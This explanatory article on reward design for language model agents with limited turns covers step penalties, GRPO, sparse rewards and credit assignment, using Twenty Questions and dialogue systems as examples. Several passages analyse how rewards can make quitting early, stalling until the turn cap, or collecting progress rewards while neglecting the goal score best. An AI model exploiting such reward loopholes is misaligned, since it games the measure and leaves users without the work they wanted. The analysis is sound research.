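# Reward structure for language model agents that must reach a goal in limited turns

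## What is being rewarded when an agent has limited turns?

A language model agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it asks a question, runs a search or calls a program, reads the reply, and picks its next action based on everything so far. Many such tasks limit the number of steps, because people lose patience with questions and searches take time and money. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it make many attempts, giving each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and adjusting the model so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. The designer decides what to reward. The obvious choice is success at the end, but a designer can also subtract reward for every step or add reward for steps that look like progress. The mixture affects both which behaviour scores best and how easily a model can learn it. Most published experiments on language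 model agents of this kind date from 2025 and 2026, and they train fairly small open models against simulated people.

### Twenty Questions

The game Twenty Questions is a convenient test case. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to name it within twenty yes-or-no questions. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models on a version in which language models play both parts. The questioner has 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model is given the secret word and answers the questions. It is usually called a user simulator because it stands in for a person. Each turn consists of one action by the questioner and the reply. A guess also takes a turn, and the game ends after a correct guess or the twentieth turn.

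If the answers are always right, twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 2^20, or 1,048,576, objects. This is because k answers can form at most 2^k different sequences, and the questioner cannot tell apart two objects that produce the same sequence. If the winning guess has to fit inside the twenty turns, the questioner must use the last turn to name the object. That leaves nineteen questions for narrowing down the options and lowers the limit to 2^19, or 524,288.

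Reaching the limit takes questions that split the remaining candidates exactly in half every time. A question whose answer is yes with probability p yields, on average,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is the value of a perfect halving. The formula gives 1 bit at p = 0.5 but only 0.47 at p = 0.1. Twenty questions that each apply to one remaining candidate in ten therefore yield about 9.4 bits, enough for some 670 objects instead of a million. A repeated question yields nothing.

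Actual play falls far below the bound. For their benchmark, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023), in *LMRL Gym*, drew the secret from only 158 objects. Eight perfect questions and a guess would always find it. In the 100,000 games that they generated by having two fine-tuned models play each other, the guesser succeeded 31% of the time. Auzina and colleagues used about 2,000 words in all, which eleven perfect questions could tell apart, and two large general-purpose models with no special training for the game, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters, found the test words in 14% and 9% of games. (Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

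Part of the explanation is that the questioner never sees the list of candidates. It cannot count how many words a question would rule out, so it relies on a rough sense of what sort of word the secret might be, and its questions split the candidates unevenly. The answerer can also be wrong, or the right answer can be "it depends", and the bound assumes that neither happens. The success rates alone do not show how much each of these problems reduces success.

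Many practical tasks have the same structure. A coding assistant that receives a vague request can ask the user a few questions before writing code, and the hidden object is what the user wants. A support agent diagnosing a customer's broken router can ask which lights are on, or have the customer restart it, before naming the fault. A research agent looks for a fact in a large collection of documents with a limited number of searches. The 2^k bound does not apply to the research agent, because a search can return far more than two different pages of results. With m possible replies to each action, the bound becomes m^k, which is rarely a constraint. The cap on turns still applies, as does the question of what to reward.

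### The ingredients of a reward

An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from the first turn to success, a final answer or the turn cap, which is the maximum number of turns allowed. The return is the sum of all the rewards in an episode. An agent's policy assigns a probability to every possible next action, given the history of the episode so far. A language model's weights determine its policy, so training changes the policy by changing the weights. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest average return over all the secrets the answerer might hold and all the replies it might give.

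Nearly every reward scheme for such tasks is a special case of one formula:

G = R·s − c·n + (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here G is the return and n is the number of turns used. The variable s is 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it did not, so the agent receives the terminal reward R once, at the end, only if it reached the goal. The step penalty c is a fixed amount subtracted for each turn. The terms b₁ to bₙ are intermediate rewards, given for apparent progress before the outcome is known.

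Suppose an agent earns R = 1 for naming the word, loses c = 0.02 per turn, gets no intermediate rewards and has at most 20 turns. If it names the word on turn 8, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. If it does so on turn 15, it earns 0.70. If it uses all 20 turns and fails, it ends with −0.40. With c = 0, both wins would earn 1 and the failure would earn 0.

Some designers also give a negative reward for failure. If every episode ends in either success or failure, giving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss is equivalent to giving 2 for a win and 0 for a loss, then subtracting 1 from every episode. Subtracting the same constant from every episode doesn't change which policy is best, so the penalty has the same effect as a larger reward for winning. Others use a discount, which multiplies a reward k turns in the future by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1. This makes a late success worth a little less than an early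 one, even without an explicit penalty for each turn. The formula above omits discounting.

### From fixed question lists to language models

Two groups trained Twenty Questions players by reinforcement learning in 2018, and neither used a language model. *Playing 20 Question Game with Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a player with a list of 1,000 famous people and 500 questions. It kept a probability for every person, updated the probabilities after each answer, and fed them to a small neural network that chose the next question. After twenty questions it made one guess, and received +30 if it was right and −30 if it was wrong. It won 94% of games against a simulated user, about the same as a hand-engineered program that chose questions by an entropy measure and had been in commercial use for over a year. Against real people, who make mistakes,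 it won 75.9% of 1,000 games, compared with 71.3% for the older program, a gap of a little over two standard errors. *Learning-to-Ask* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2018) rewarded its player with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and reported much larger gains over an entropy method. Its player won 85.4% of games compared with 51.6% when there were 500 people to choose from, and 62.4% compared with 28.7% when there were 10,440. But Chen, Lou and colleagues built that entropy method themselves and tested only on simulated players, so some of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

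By 2023 language models could ask and answer questions in free text. Abdulhai and colleagues made Twenty Questions one of the eight tasks in LMRL Gym, a benchmark for multi-turn reinforcement learning with language. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every question except the correct guess. The benchmark also includes Guess My City, a variant that allows open-ended questions. Free text removed the list of candidates and the menu of questions that had made the 2018 systems manageable.

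### How a reward becomes a change in the model

Much of the recent work trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization. That older method usually trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will go, then compares the actual result with the prediction. GRPO drops the second network and instead has the model attempt the same task several times, comparing each result with the group's average.

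Each attempt that the model generates during training is a rollout. If rollout i earns return Gᵢ, GRPO gives it the advantage

Aᵢ = (Gᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean return of the group and σ is its standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Training then makes the text that the model wrote in a rollout with a positive advantage more likely, and the text in a rollout with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. As Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set it out, the standard form applies the same advantage to every token of the rollout. In a won game of Twenty Questions, a wasted question gets exactly as much credit as the one that cracked it.

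Suppose a model plays four games with the same secret word, wins two and loses two, and earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation. Each win gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each loss gets −1. With one win in four, the single win gets +1.73 and each loss −0.58: the rarer the success, the harder the update pushes towards it. If all four games end the same way, every return equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the model nothing. (The standard deviation is then zero too, and the formula in *OR Else* (2026) includes a small positive constant to avoid dividing by it.)

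If we add the penalty of 0.02 per turn from the earlier example, and the two wins come on turns 8 and 15, the returns are 0.84, 0.70, −0.40 and −0.40, and the advantages are +1.12, +0.88, −1.00 and −1.00. The model still learns mostly to win, with some extra weight on the quicker win.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean return and divides by the standard deviation, so adding 5 to every return or multiplying every return by 30 leaves the advantages unchanged. With no other rewards, the +30 and −30 of Hu and colleagues, the +1 and −1 of Chen and colleagues, and a plain 1 and 0 would all produce the same update. The designer therefore only has to choose how large any penalty for using turns and any intermediate rewards are relative to the terminal reward.

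Researchers disagree about whether to divide by σ. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the scale of the rewards matters again. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), omitting it gives less weight in training to tasks on which the model rarely succeeds, and those rare successes may be what the model needs to learn from.

### Three aims for one number

A designer usually wants the agent to reach the goal, reach it quickly, and receive a signal it can learn from. A single reward per rollout has to serve all three aims, which can conflict.

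Hu and colleagues did not reward speed in their game, because the player always asked all twenty questions before guessing. When they checked afterwards how many it needed, it won 80% of simulated games with 14 questions, and questions beyond the 18th made almost no difference. Whether the last two questions were wasted depends on what else they could have been used for. Chen and colleagues had a use for spare questions, because their system was also meant to collect facts about the people in its database. They found that 17 questions were enough to identify the target well among 500 candidates, and used the other three to fill gaps in the data. Each extra question used to identify the target would have left one fewer for collecting facts.

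The ratio of the per-turn penalty c to the success reward R determines how much chance of success an agent should give up to save a turn. Suppose one policy reaches the goal in 80% of episodes and takes 12 turns on average, while another reaches it in 70% and takes 6. With R = 1 and c = 0.01, the slower policy has the higher average return, 0.68 against 0.64. At c = 0.02, the faster policy does better, 0.58 against 0.56. The two break even at a c of about 0.017, where saving six turns offsets a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an extra turn and a failure each matter to the user.

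A reward can rank policies exactly as the designer would and still be hard to learn from. Hu and colleagues' win-or-lose reward had this problem because it gave useful and useless questions the same immediate reward of zero. They trained another network to predict the final return, squashed onto a scale from 0 to 1, from the current probabilities and the chosen question. Since a win added 30 points and a loss subtracted 30, the squashed return was almost exactly 1 after a win and close to 0 after a loss, so the network in effect estimated the chance of winning. Using that estimate as the immediate reward for each question raised the win rate in simulation from 89% to 94%.

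The repair also changed the player's objective from winning alone to winning plus the network's scores for its questions. The distortion was probably slight in this case, because twenty rewards of at most 1 each cannot outweigh the 60-point difference between a win and a loss. Larger rewards, or a worse estimate of progress, would leave more room for a policy that collects these rewards and neglects winning. A penalty per turn can also serve two purposes. A designer may include it because turns use resources, or because it makes otherwise identical rollouts earn different returns, which gives GRPO something to compare. The size that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

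## What does a charge per turn make the best policy do?

If an agent earns a fixed reward for success and faces no limit except the turn cap, a success on turn 3 is worth as much as one on turn 20, so the best policy is whichever one succeeds most often. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that extra questions can't hurt an ideal agent under this reward. The agent can always ignore a reply and make the guess it would have made anyway, so one more observation never lowers the expected quality of its best decision. An agent that has worked out the word after eleven questions earns the same return whether it names the word at once or asks seven pointless questions first.

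Tuisov's proof covers only questions that gather information and have no other effect, so it excludes tasks in which an intermediate action changes the outside world. For example, it does not cover a case where a customer hangs up after the ninth question about a router, because that question lowered the chance of success.

### When another question is worth its price

A step penalty gives the agent a reason to stop. Suppose success pays 1, each question costs c, and p is the agent's chance of being right if it guesses now. Let V be the highest average return the agent can get from its current position onwards. Then V is the larger of two quantities:

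- p, the value of guessing now
- −c + (the average of V after the reply), for the best available question

This is Tuisov's Bellman equation for priced computation, rewritten in terms of reward instead of loss. A Bellman equation defines the value of a position through the values of the positions that can follow it. The V after the reply already includes everything the agent might do later, so the agent is comparing an immediate guess with the best complete plan that starts with a question. A plan that raises the chance of success from p to p′, and takes k more questions on average, beats guessing now if

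p′ − p > c·k

Charges from earlier turns don't appear in this condition, because the agent has paid them whatever it does next.

In an example game, the agent must guess which of eight equally likely candidates is correct. Each question halves the remaining candidates. The agent can guess at any time without a charge, but a wrong guess earns a reward of 0 and ends the episode.

| Questions before guessing | Chance of success | Average return | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.3 |
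|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 − c | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 2c | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 − 3c | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Asking all three questions is best if 1 − 3c is more than 0.125, which means c is below about 0.29. Above that charge, the agent should guess immediately. Asking one or two questions is never best, and neither is a plan that keeps asking after one answer but guesses after the other. As c passes about 0.29, the best policy therefore switches from three questions directly to none, and its success rate falls from 100% to 12.5%.

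At c = 0.2, asking three questions is best, but asking one is worse than asking none. The first question adds 0.125 to the chance of success, the second adds 0.25 and the third adds 0.5. Because the first question adds less than its charge, an agent that looks only one question ahead guesses at once and earns 0.125 instead of 0.40.

Decision analysts call this one-step reasoning myopic. They rely on it because the exact calculation has to consider every possible sequence of observations, according to Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) gives an example with noisy measurements, where the task is to choose between an item of known value and an item of uncertain value. One measurement of the uncertain item isn't worth the charge, but several in a row are, so a program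 that considers a single measurement at a time takes none.

A myopic agent can also fail to tell a good question from a bad one. In the eight-candidate game, asking about a single candidate raises the chance of an immediate correct guess from 1/8 to 1/4. One time in eight the answer is yes and the agent is certain. Otherwise seven candidates remain and it guesses right one time in seven. A question that halves the candidates also raises the chance to 1/4. Halving is better only because it leaves four candidates, which the next two questions can narrow to one.

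The price at which an agent should give up depends on how much work remains. With 2^k equally likely candidates and perfect questions, asking beats an immediate guess when

c < (1 − 2^−k) / k

The charge per turn above which an agent should guess instead of ask is 0.5 with two candidates left, 0.29 with eight, and about 0.09 with the 2,000 or so words that Auzina and colleagues used. At a charge of 0.4, an agent facing eight candidates should guess, but if the user mentions something that leaves only two, it should ask.

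Agents that ask weaker questions should give up at a much smaller penalty per turn. If an agent won 14% of its games, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did with those words, and used 19 turns per game on average, a penalty above about 0.007 per turn would outweigh the reward from its wins. The same penalty can therefore make it best to abandon hard tasks without changing the best policy for easy ones.

### Giving up

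An agent can give up only if it can end the episode. In the eight-candidate game, it can do so by guessing. A dialogue system can say goodbye, and a research agent can submit an answer it has little confidence in. In Auzina and colleagues' version of Twenty Questions, a wrong guess just uses a turn, so a losing agent has to keep playing until it reaches the turn limit.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, studied planning problems in which the goal can become unreachable. In one version they put a finite price D on failure. The agent pays D and gives up as soon as the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more. (D corresponds to the success reward R, which is what an agent loses by failing.)

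Their example is someone who remembers on the day of a concert that they have a ticket, but the concert is in another city. A business jet is very expensive but almost certain to arrive in time. A regular flight with a layover is much cheaper, but a missed connection means missing the concert. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the regular flight is the rational choice. An agent with a step penalty likewise weighs the risk of failure against the penalty for taking more steps.

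Kolobov and colleagues propose a different rule for cases where no finite penalty for failure is acceptable, such as an ascent of Everest. The agent first maximises its chance of success, and considers cost only when choosing among policies that tie. They show that the optimal policy under a finite penalty D is also optimal under this rule if D is large enough. Similarly, if the step penalty c is small enough, its only effect is to make the agent choose the fastest of the most reliable policies.

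A simple bound shows how small c has to be. If episodes last between 1 turn and N turns, two policies can differ by at most c(N − 1) in what they pay for turns. The policy with the best return therefore succeeds at most c(N − 1)/R less often than the most reliable policy. With R = 1 and N = 20, the most it could sacrifice is 38 percentage points at c = 0.02 and 1.9 points at c = 0.001. The actual sacrifice can be much smaller, and in the eight-candidate game it is zero at both prices. (The bound concerns the best policy only. GRPO rescales returns within each group, so even a tiny penalty can have a large effect on training.)

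### The precedent in spoken dialogue systems

Researchers on spoken dialogue systems were working with this trade-off 25 years ago. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) treats dialogue design as an optimisation problem whose objective combines several aspects of the conversation. Under some further assumptions, a dialogue system can be described as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning.

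Barzilay (2004), in *Dialogue Systems*, a set of lecture slides, works through a small problem of this kind. A system has to fill in a day and a month, and it can ask for both in one question or for each separately. Speech recognition gets a value wrong with probability p₁ after a simple question and p₂ after a combined one. Each action by the system costs Wᵢ, including the final one that closes the dialogue. Each wrong value costs Wₑ and each missing value costs W_f. The average costs of the three strategies are:

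- Close at once: Wᵢ + 2W_f
- Ask for the whole date, then close: 2Wᵢ + 2p₂Wₑ
- Ask for the day, ask for the month, then close: 3Wᵢ + 2p₁Wₑ

Suppose that wrong and missing values both cost 5, and that the error rates are 10% for simple questions and 30% for combined ones. Separate questions are cheapest while an action costs less than 2. Between 2 and 7, the combined question is cheapest, because saving a turn outweighs the extra errors. Above 7, the best strategy is to close the dialogue without asking anything. (These numbers are only illustrative. The general thresholds printed on the slides don't quite match the listed costs, so the figures here come directly from the costs.)

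Later work mostly settled on a simpler reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) describes the usual reward as a turn penalty plus a success reward, which is zero if the dialogue fails. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) uses the same structure. *Cross-domain Dialogue Policy Transfer via Simultaneous Speech-act and Slot Alignment* (2018) sets the reward at −1 per turn and +20 for success within 20 turns, following PyDial, a software package for dialogue research. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) uses the same amounts but allows up to 25 turns.

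With these numbers, the penalty for each turn is one-twentieth of the reward for success, so ten more turns are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Under the 25-turn cap, a system scores −5 if it satisfies the user on turn 25, but −1 if it ends the conversation on turn 1. *WeaSuL* (2021) warns that a small constant penalty per turn may lead a system to end the conversation prematurely. The stopping rule explains how ending early could be the best policy and not just a failure of training.

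### LMRL Gym's reward

The charge per turn is much larger relative to the success reward in LMRL Gym. In both Twenty Questions and Guess My City, Abdulhai and colleagues charge 1 for every question except the winning guess, so a win on question n scores −(n − 1) and a failure scores −20. This is the same as giving a reward of 1 for success and charging 1 for every turn, so R and c are equal. A win on question 20 scores −19, only one point better than a failure, and a win on question 5 is also one point better than a win on question 6.

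Suppose one agent always wins, and always on question 18. It scores −17. A second agent wins on question 5 in a quarter of its games and fails in the rest. Its average is

0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × (−20) = −16

The second agent has the higher return although it loses three games in four. It would match the reliable agent if it won only 3 games in 16, or about 19%. Both agents are hypothetical, and their returns are calculated from the published reward rule, not measured in an experiment. Raising the success reward from 1 to 3 while keeping the charge at 1 would put the reliable agent ahead, with a return of −15 against −15.5.

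It is less clear how much this affects LMRL Gym itself. With 158 possible objects, an early guess is unlikely to be right, and questions that split the candidates evenly make wins both quicker and more frequent. A perfect questioner would therefore not have to choose between speed and reliability, but a weaker player might, for instance if it could either follow a hunch about one category or work slowly through all of them.

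The reward also makes the benchmark's results harder to interpret, because Abdulhai and colleagues compare methods by average return. Their best trained player averaged −13.9 on Twenty Questions. An agent could get that score by winning every game at around question 15, or by winning 38% of its games on question 5 and losing the rest.

### Decay, and charging only for successes

A designer can reward speed without subtracting a fixed amount from every episode. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a multiplicative decay, which is equivalent to discounting a terminal reward. A correct answer after t exploratory steps earns a reward of g^t, with g between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns 0.

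In one of their tasks, a model can answer a factual question from memory or first retrieve some text. It should retrieve if

g × (chance of being right after retrieval) ≥ (chance of being right now)

Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered 22.6% of the questions correctly when it never retrieved and 57.8% when it always did. If it had to either always or never retrieve, retrieval would be worthwhile for g above about 0.39. It can do better by choosing whether to retrieve for each question, since retrieval adds little when the model can answer correctly without it.

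Ding and colleagues also study a game in which one of several boxes contains a prize. The agent can commit to a box or check one first, and each check multiplies its eventual reward by g. They describe the optimal policy as committing to the most likely box if its probability is above g, and otherwise checking that box. Committing is right above g, because an agent that checks a box can never earn more than g. But committing can also be better below g. With three equally likely boxes and g = 0.4, committing immediately earns 0.33 on average, while checking first earns 0.27, because a check reduces the reward and often leaves two boxes, so the agent may still have to guess.

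Applying any such rule requires estimates of the probabilities. On 100 three-box problems, Qwen3-8B earned 0.476 on average when the prompt omitted the probabilities and 0.625 when it included them, with no training in either case.

Another option is to subtract the charge only from successful episodes. A success on turn t then earns 1 − ct, and a failure earns 0 regardless of when the episode ends. The table compares the three forms, all with a success reward of 1. For each form, the last column gives the charge per turn at which the two hypothetical agents from the LMRL Gym example have equal average returns.

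| Form | Success on turn t | Failure on turn t | Best plan with eight candidates | The two agents tie at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive penalty | 1 − ct | −ct | 3 questions if c < 0.29, otherwise none | c ≈ 0.43 |
| Multiplicative decay | g^t | 0 | 3 questions if g > 0.5, otherwise none | g ≈ 0.90 |
| Charge on success only | 1 − ct | 0 | 3 questions if c < 0.25, 2 up to 0.33, 1 up to 0.5, then none | c ≈ 0.045 |

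Only the additive penalty rewards giving up early. An agent with no chance of success loses c for every further turn, so failing on turn 2 is better than failing on turn 20. Under decay, all failures receive a reward of 0, so even a tiny chance of success makes continuing better than quitting. The same is true if the charge applies only to successes, as long as ct stays below 1. At c = 0.05, a success on turn 20 receives a reward of 0, and at any higher c it receives less than a failure.

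All three forms can still favour a quick gamble over a slow and reliable plan. With g = 0.9, the agent that wins a quarter of its games on question 5 averages 0.25 × 0.9^5, or about 0.148, almost the same as the agent that always wins on question 18, which gets 0.9^18, or about 0.150. With g = 0.85, the unreliable agent is well ahead, 0.111 to 0.054. With g = 0.95, the reliable one leads, 0.397 to 0.193.

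The additive penalty has a high break-even charge in the table because the unreliable agent's failures last all twenty turns, and the penalty applies to every turn. If the agent could quit after question 5, the break-even charge would fall from 0.43 to about 0.058. Whether an additive penalty discourages unreliable play therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can end the episode. Under the other two forms, quitting would not change the agent's return.

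A negative reward for failure is harmless without decay, but combining the two can create a different problem. If the reward for a loss is −1 and it also decays, losing on turn t gives −g^t, which gets closer to zero as t increases. An agent that expects to lose then does best by stalling until the turn cap.

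## Why is a reward given only at the end hard to learn from?

If a designer rewards only success and doesn't penalize extra turns, the best policy is the one that succeeds most often. But the model has to find that policy by trial and error, which is hard when the reward comes only at the end. Often the rollouts in a group all succeed or all fail, so their rewards are equal and GRPO has no differences to learn from. When some succeed and others fail, the reward doesn't show which turns made the difference.

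### Groups with no signal

Suppose every success earns the same reward, every failure earns the same lower reward, and each rollout succeeds independently with probability p. All G rollouts in a group succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group teaches the model nothing is therefore

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance of success | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
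|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.10 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 66% | 43% | 19% |

Larger groups are less likely to give no signal, but they don't raise the success rate. At a success rate of p = 0.01, training needs about 108 rollouts per informative group when the group size G is 16, and about 104 when G is 8. In Twenty Questions, nearly all of those rollouts run for all twenty turns, and the user simulator has to answer each turn.

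An average success rate can also understate the problem. Suppose a model wins 10% of its games because it wins 20% of the time with half of the secret words and never with the other half. Then 51% of groups of 16 contain no signal, compared with 19% if it won 10% of the time with every word. The model also learns nothing from the hardest words, because it never wins with them.

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem on SWE-Gym, a set of real programming tasks that an agent solves by editing code over many turns. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if the agent's code passed the full test suite and 0 otherwise. The score rose only from 4% to 4.2%. Each group had four rollouts, so if the model started with a 4% chance of success on every task, all four would have failed in about 85% of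 groups, leaving GRPO no signal to learn from in those groups.

When Wang and Ammanabrolu rewarded the proportion of tests passed instead, the score reached 22%. This reward also comes at the end, but it can differ between rollouts that all fail, so GRPO can compare them. Some of the gain may have come from the second reward being closer to what they measured, if the "test suite passing ratios" they report for SWE-Gym mean the share of tests passed. They evaluated on only 25 tasks. Many tasks have no natural partial result to reward. At the end of a game of Twenty Questions, for example, the agent has either named the word or not.

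### Warming up on example games

If a model never succeeds, GRPO has no success to reinforce. Developers therefore often start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example episodes. Wang and Ammanabrolu had to do this for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, because their base model solved none of the tasks. After fine-tuning on 300 examples, it solved about 47% (judging from the gains they report), and reinforcement learning raised this to 74%.

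A warm-up can also greatly reduce the reinforcement learning needed when the model does succeed occasionally. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters won 17% of simple text adventure games generated by TextWorld. Reinforcement learning on 5,000 episodes raised this to 88%. A warm-up on 60 example games, followed by reinforcement learning on 400 episodes, raised it to 85%.

However, training on 100 example games with no reinforcement learning did better than either, at 95%. Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend the mixture because it generalised better to larger games, but the difference was 59% against 55% on 100 test games, which is well within chance. The examples were also unusually good, since TextWorld supplies a correct solution to every game it generates. When Wang and Ammanabrolu warmed up a TextWorld agent on ALFWorld examples, or the reverse, training quickly collapsed.

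A model that already succeeds fairly often has less need of a warm-up. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained customer-service agents with reinforcement learning against a simulated user, after a warm-up on about 2,000 example dialogues. Their 32-billion-parameter model completed 50.2% of the retail tasks in the TAU2-Bench benchmark before any training, 61.6% with reinforcement learning alone, and 67.3% with the full procedure. On telecom support, which was not among the training domains, the warm-up by itself lowered the success rate from 24.8% to 19.3%. Adding reinforcement learning raised it to 28.3%.

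### The same credit for every turn

Once a group contains both successes and failures, the next problem is credit assignment, which means working out which turns deserve credit or blame. GRPO doesn't address this problem and gives every turn of a rollout the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, reports that agent episodes typically run from 10 to more than 100 turns. If an agent makes a fatal mistake on turn 3 and then acts sensibly for dozens of turns, GRPO penalises the sensible turns as much as the mistake.

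Equal credit is roughly right on average but very noisy. Suppose a model wins 60% of games when it opens with a good question and 40% when it opens with a poor one, and uses both equally often. With rewards of 1 and 0, a win has an advantage of about +1 and a loss about −1. The good opening has an average advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so training will favour it in the long run. In any single game, though, its advantage is +1 or −1, and the model must play about 100 games with that opening before an average of 0.2 is two standard errors above zero.

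If the win rates were 52% and 48% instead, it would take about 2,500 games. The number of games grows with the inverse square of the effect, and in a longer episode each turn usually has a smaller effect on the result.

In the meantime the model picks up bad habits from games it won. Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProAS*, looked at the successful rollouts of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. They compared each action with a map of valid steps drawn from successful episodes. About 42% of the actions in ALFWorld, and 40% in a simulated online shop called WebShop, matched no valid step, yet GRPO reinforced them all. (A sensible action that no earlier success had used would also fail to match, so these figures may be somewhat too high.)

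These wasted actions can make the model fail later, because they stay in the text it reads before its next action. Ding, Wan and colleagues took one position in an ALFWorld task and let the model continue from it 50 times. It succeeded 82% of the time with a clean history, but only 58% when the history also contained four useless steps, even though the simulated house was in the same state. This result comes from a single position, so it shows the effect exists but not how large it usually is.

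### The echo trap

Training can also make a model worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small Qwen2.5 models in four environments:

- Bandit, a choice between two options with uncertain payoffs, which takes a single turn
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where some mistakes are irreversible
- Frozen Lake, a grid that the agent has to cross although its moves sometimes go astray
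- WebShop

Wang and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters for the first three and one with 3 billion for WebShop, and generated 16 rollouts from each starting position, with at most five turns each. In Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed. The Bandit model reasoned about its options in varied ways early in training but later repeated the same stock phrases. They call this the echo trap. Because the model trains on its own output, it reinforces whatever wording appeared in rewarded rollouts and gradually stops trying anything else. As the rollouts become more alike, so do their rewards, which again leaves groups with no signal.

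The clearest early warning of a collapse in training was a fall in the standard deviation of rewards within a group. In Frozen Lake, under Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), it dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward did not fall until step 90. In Sokoban the two fell together around step 10, so there was no warning. Erratic changes in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, often accompanied the collapse. Spikes in the size of the updates usually meant the model would not recover.

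The most effective remedy was to train only on the starting positions whose rollouts had the most varied rewards. With PPO in Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. GRPO benefited only modestly. Wang and colleagues also removed a penalty for drifting from the original model and raised the limit on how much each update could increase an action's probability. Both changes improved success rates and extended the stable phase of training.

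They suspect that sparse, delayed rewards also explain why their models stopped reasoning. In Sokoban, the written reasoning fell from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps, and some rollouts earned high rewards despite incoherent reasoning. Delay can't be the full explanation, because Bandit lasts only one turn and reasoning there also shrank, from 66 tokens to 18. The small size of the models may also matter. Training on WebShop, which used the larger model and had high rewards from the start, didn't collapse under either algorithm.

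### Paying more often

The obvious response to a sparse reward is to reward the agent more often. Wang and Ammanabrolu tested this in TextWorld, which can reward progress towards the goal because it has access to the solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which won 29% of games before training, and varied only how often it received a reward. They used PPO and RLOO, which, like GRPO, has no second network and compares each rollout with the average of the others.

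| Average turns per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (success only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

The most frequent rewards beat the terminal reward under both algorithms. In the middle setting, RLOO gained just as much, but PPO ended up no better than the untrained model. Wang and Ammanabrolu evaluated on 100 games and report one figure per setting, so PPO's drop from 41% to 29% is just short of two standard errors and may be partly chance. RLOO's rise from 35% to 55% is less likely to be chance. The experiment supports frequent rewards when the environment can measure progress correctly, which most environments can't. How to reward progress without a known solution (for example, by how much an answer changes a model's beliefs) is a separate problem.

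### Sharing out the final reward

A designer can also keep the terminal reward and change how training divides it among the turns. The oldest way uses a critic, the second network in PPO, which predicts the final reward from the episode so far. If success pays 1 and failure pays 0, the critic's prediction V is an estimate of the chance of success. In the simplest version, the credit for a turn is the change in that estimate:

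credit = V(after the turn) − V(before the turn)

On the last turn, the actual result replaces the first term. Suppose the critic gives the model a 30% chance of winning at the start of a game of Twenty Questions. A good question raises the estimate to 50%, a repeated question lowers it to 45% because it uses up a turn, and the next turn is a correct guess. The three turns get +0.20, −0.05 and +0.55. They sum to 0.70, the gap between the result and the first estimate, so the critic divides the terminal reward among the turns without adding to it.

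In Wang and Ammanabrolu's comparison on simple TextWorld games, PPO took the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15% to 88%, while GRPO reached only 18%. On larger games, a 7-billion-parameter model started at 28% and reached 72% with PPO and 36% with GRPO. Wang and Ammanabrolu had tuned their training settings using PPO, which may have put GRPO at a disadvantage. But a critic is another network to train, and its estimates can be poor. Wang and colleagues found GRPO more stable than PPO in Frozen Lake, probably because random slips make the value of a position hard to predict.

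#### Comparing rollouts that reach the same state

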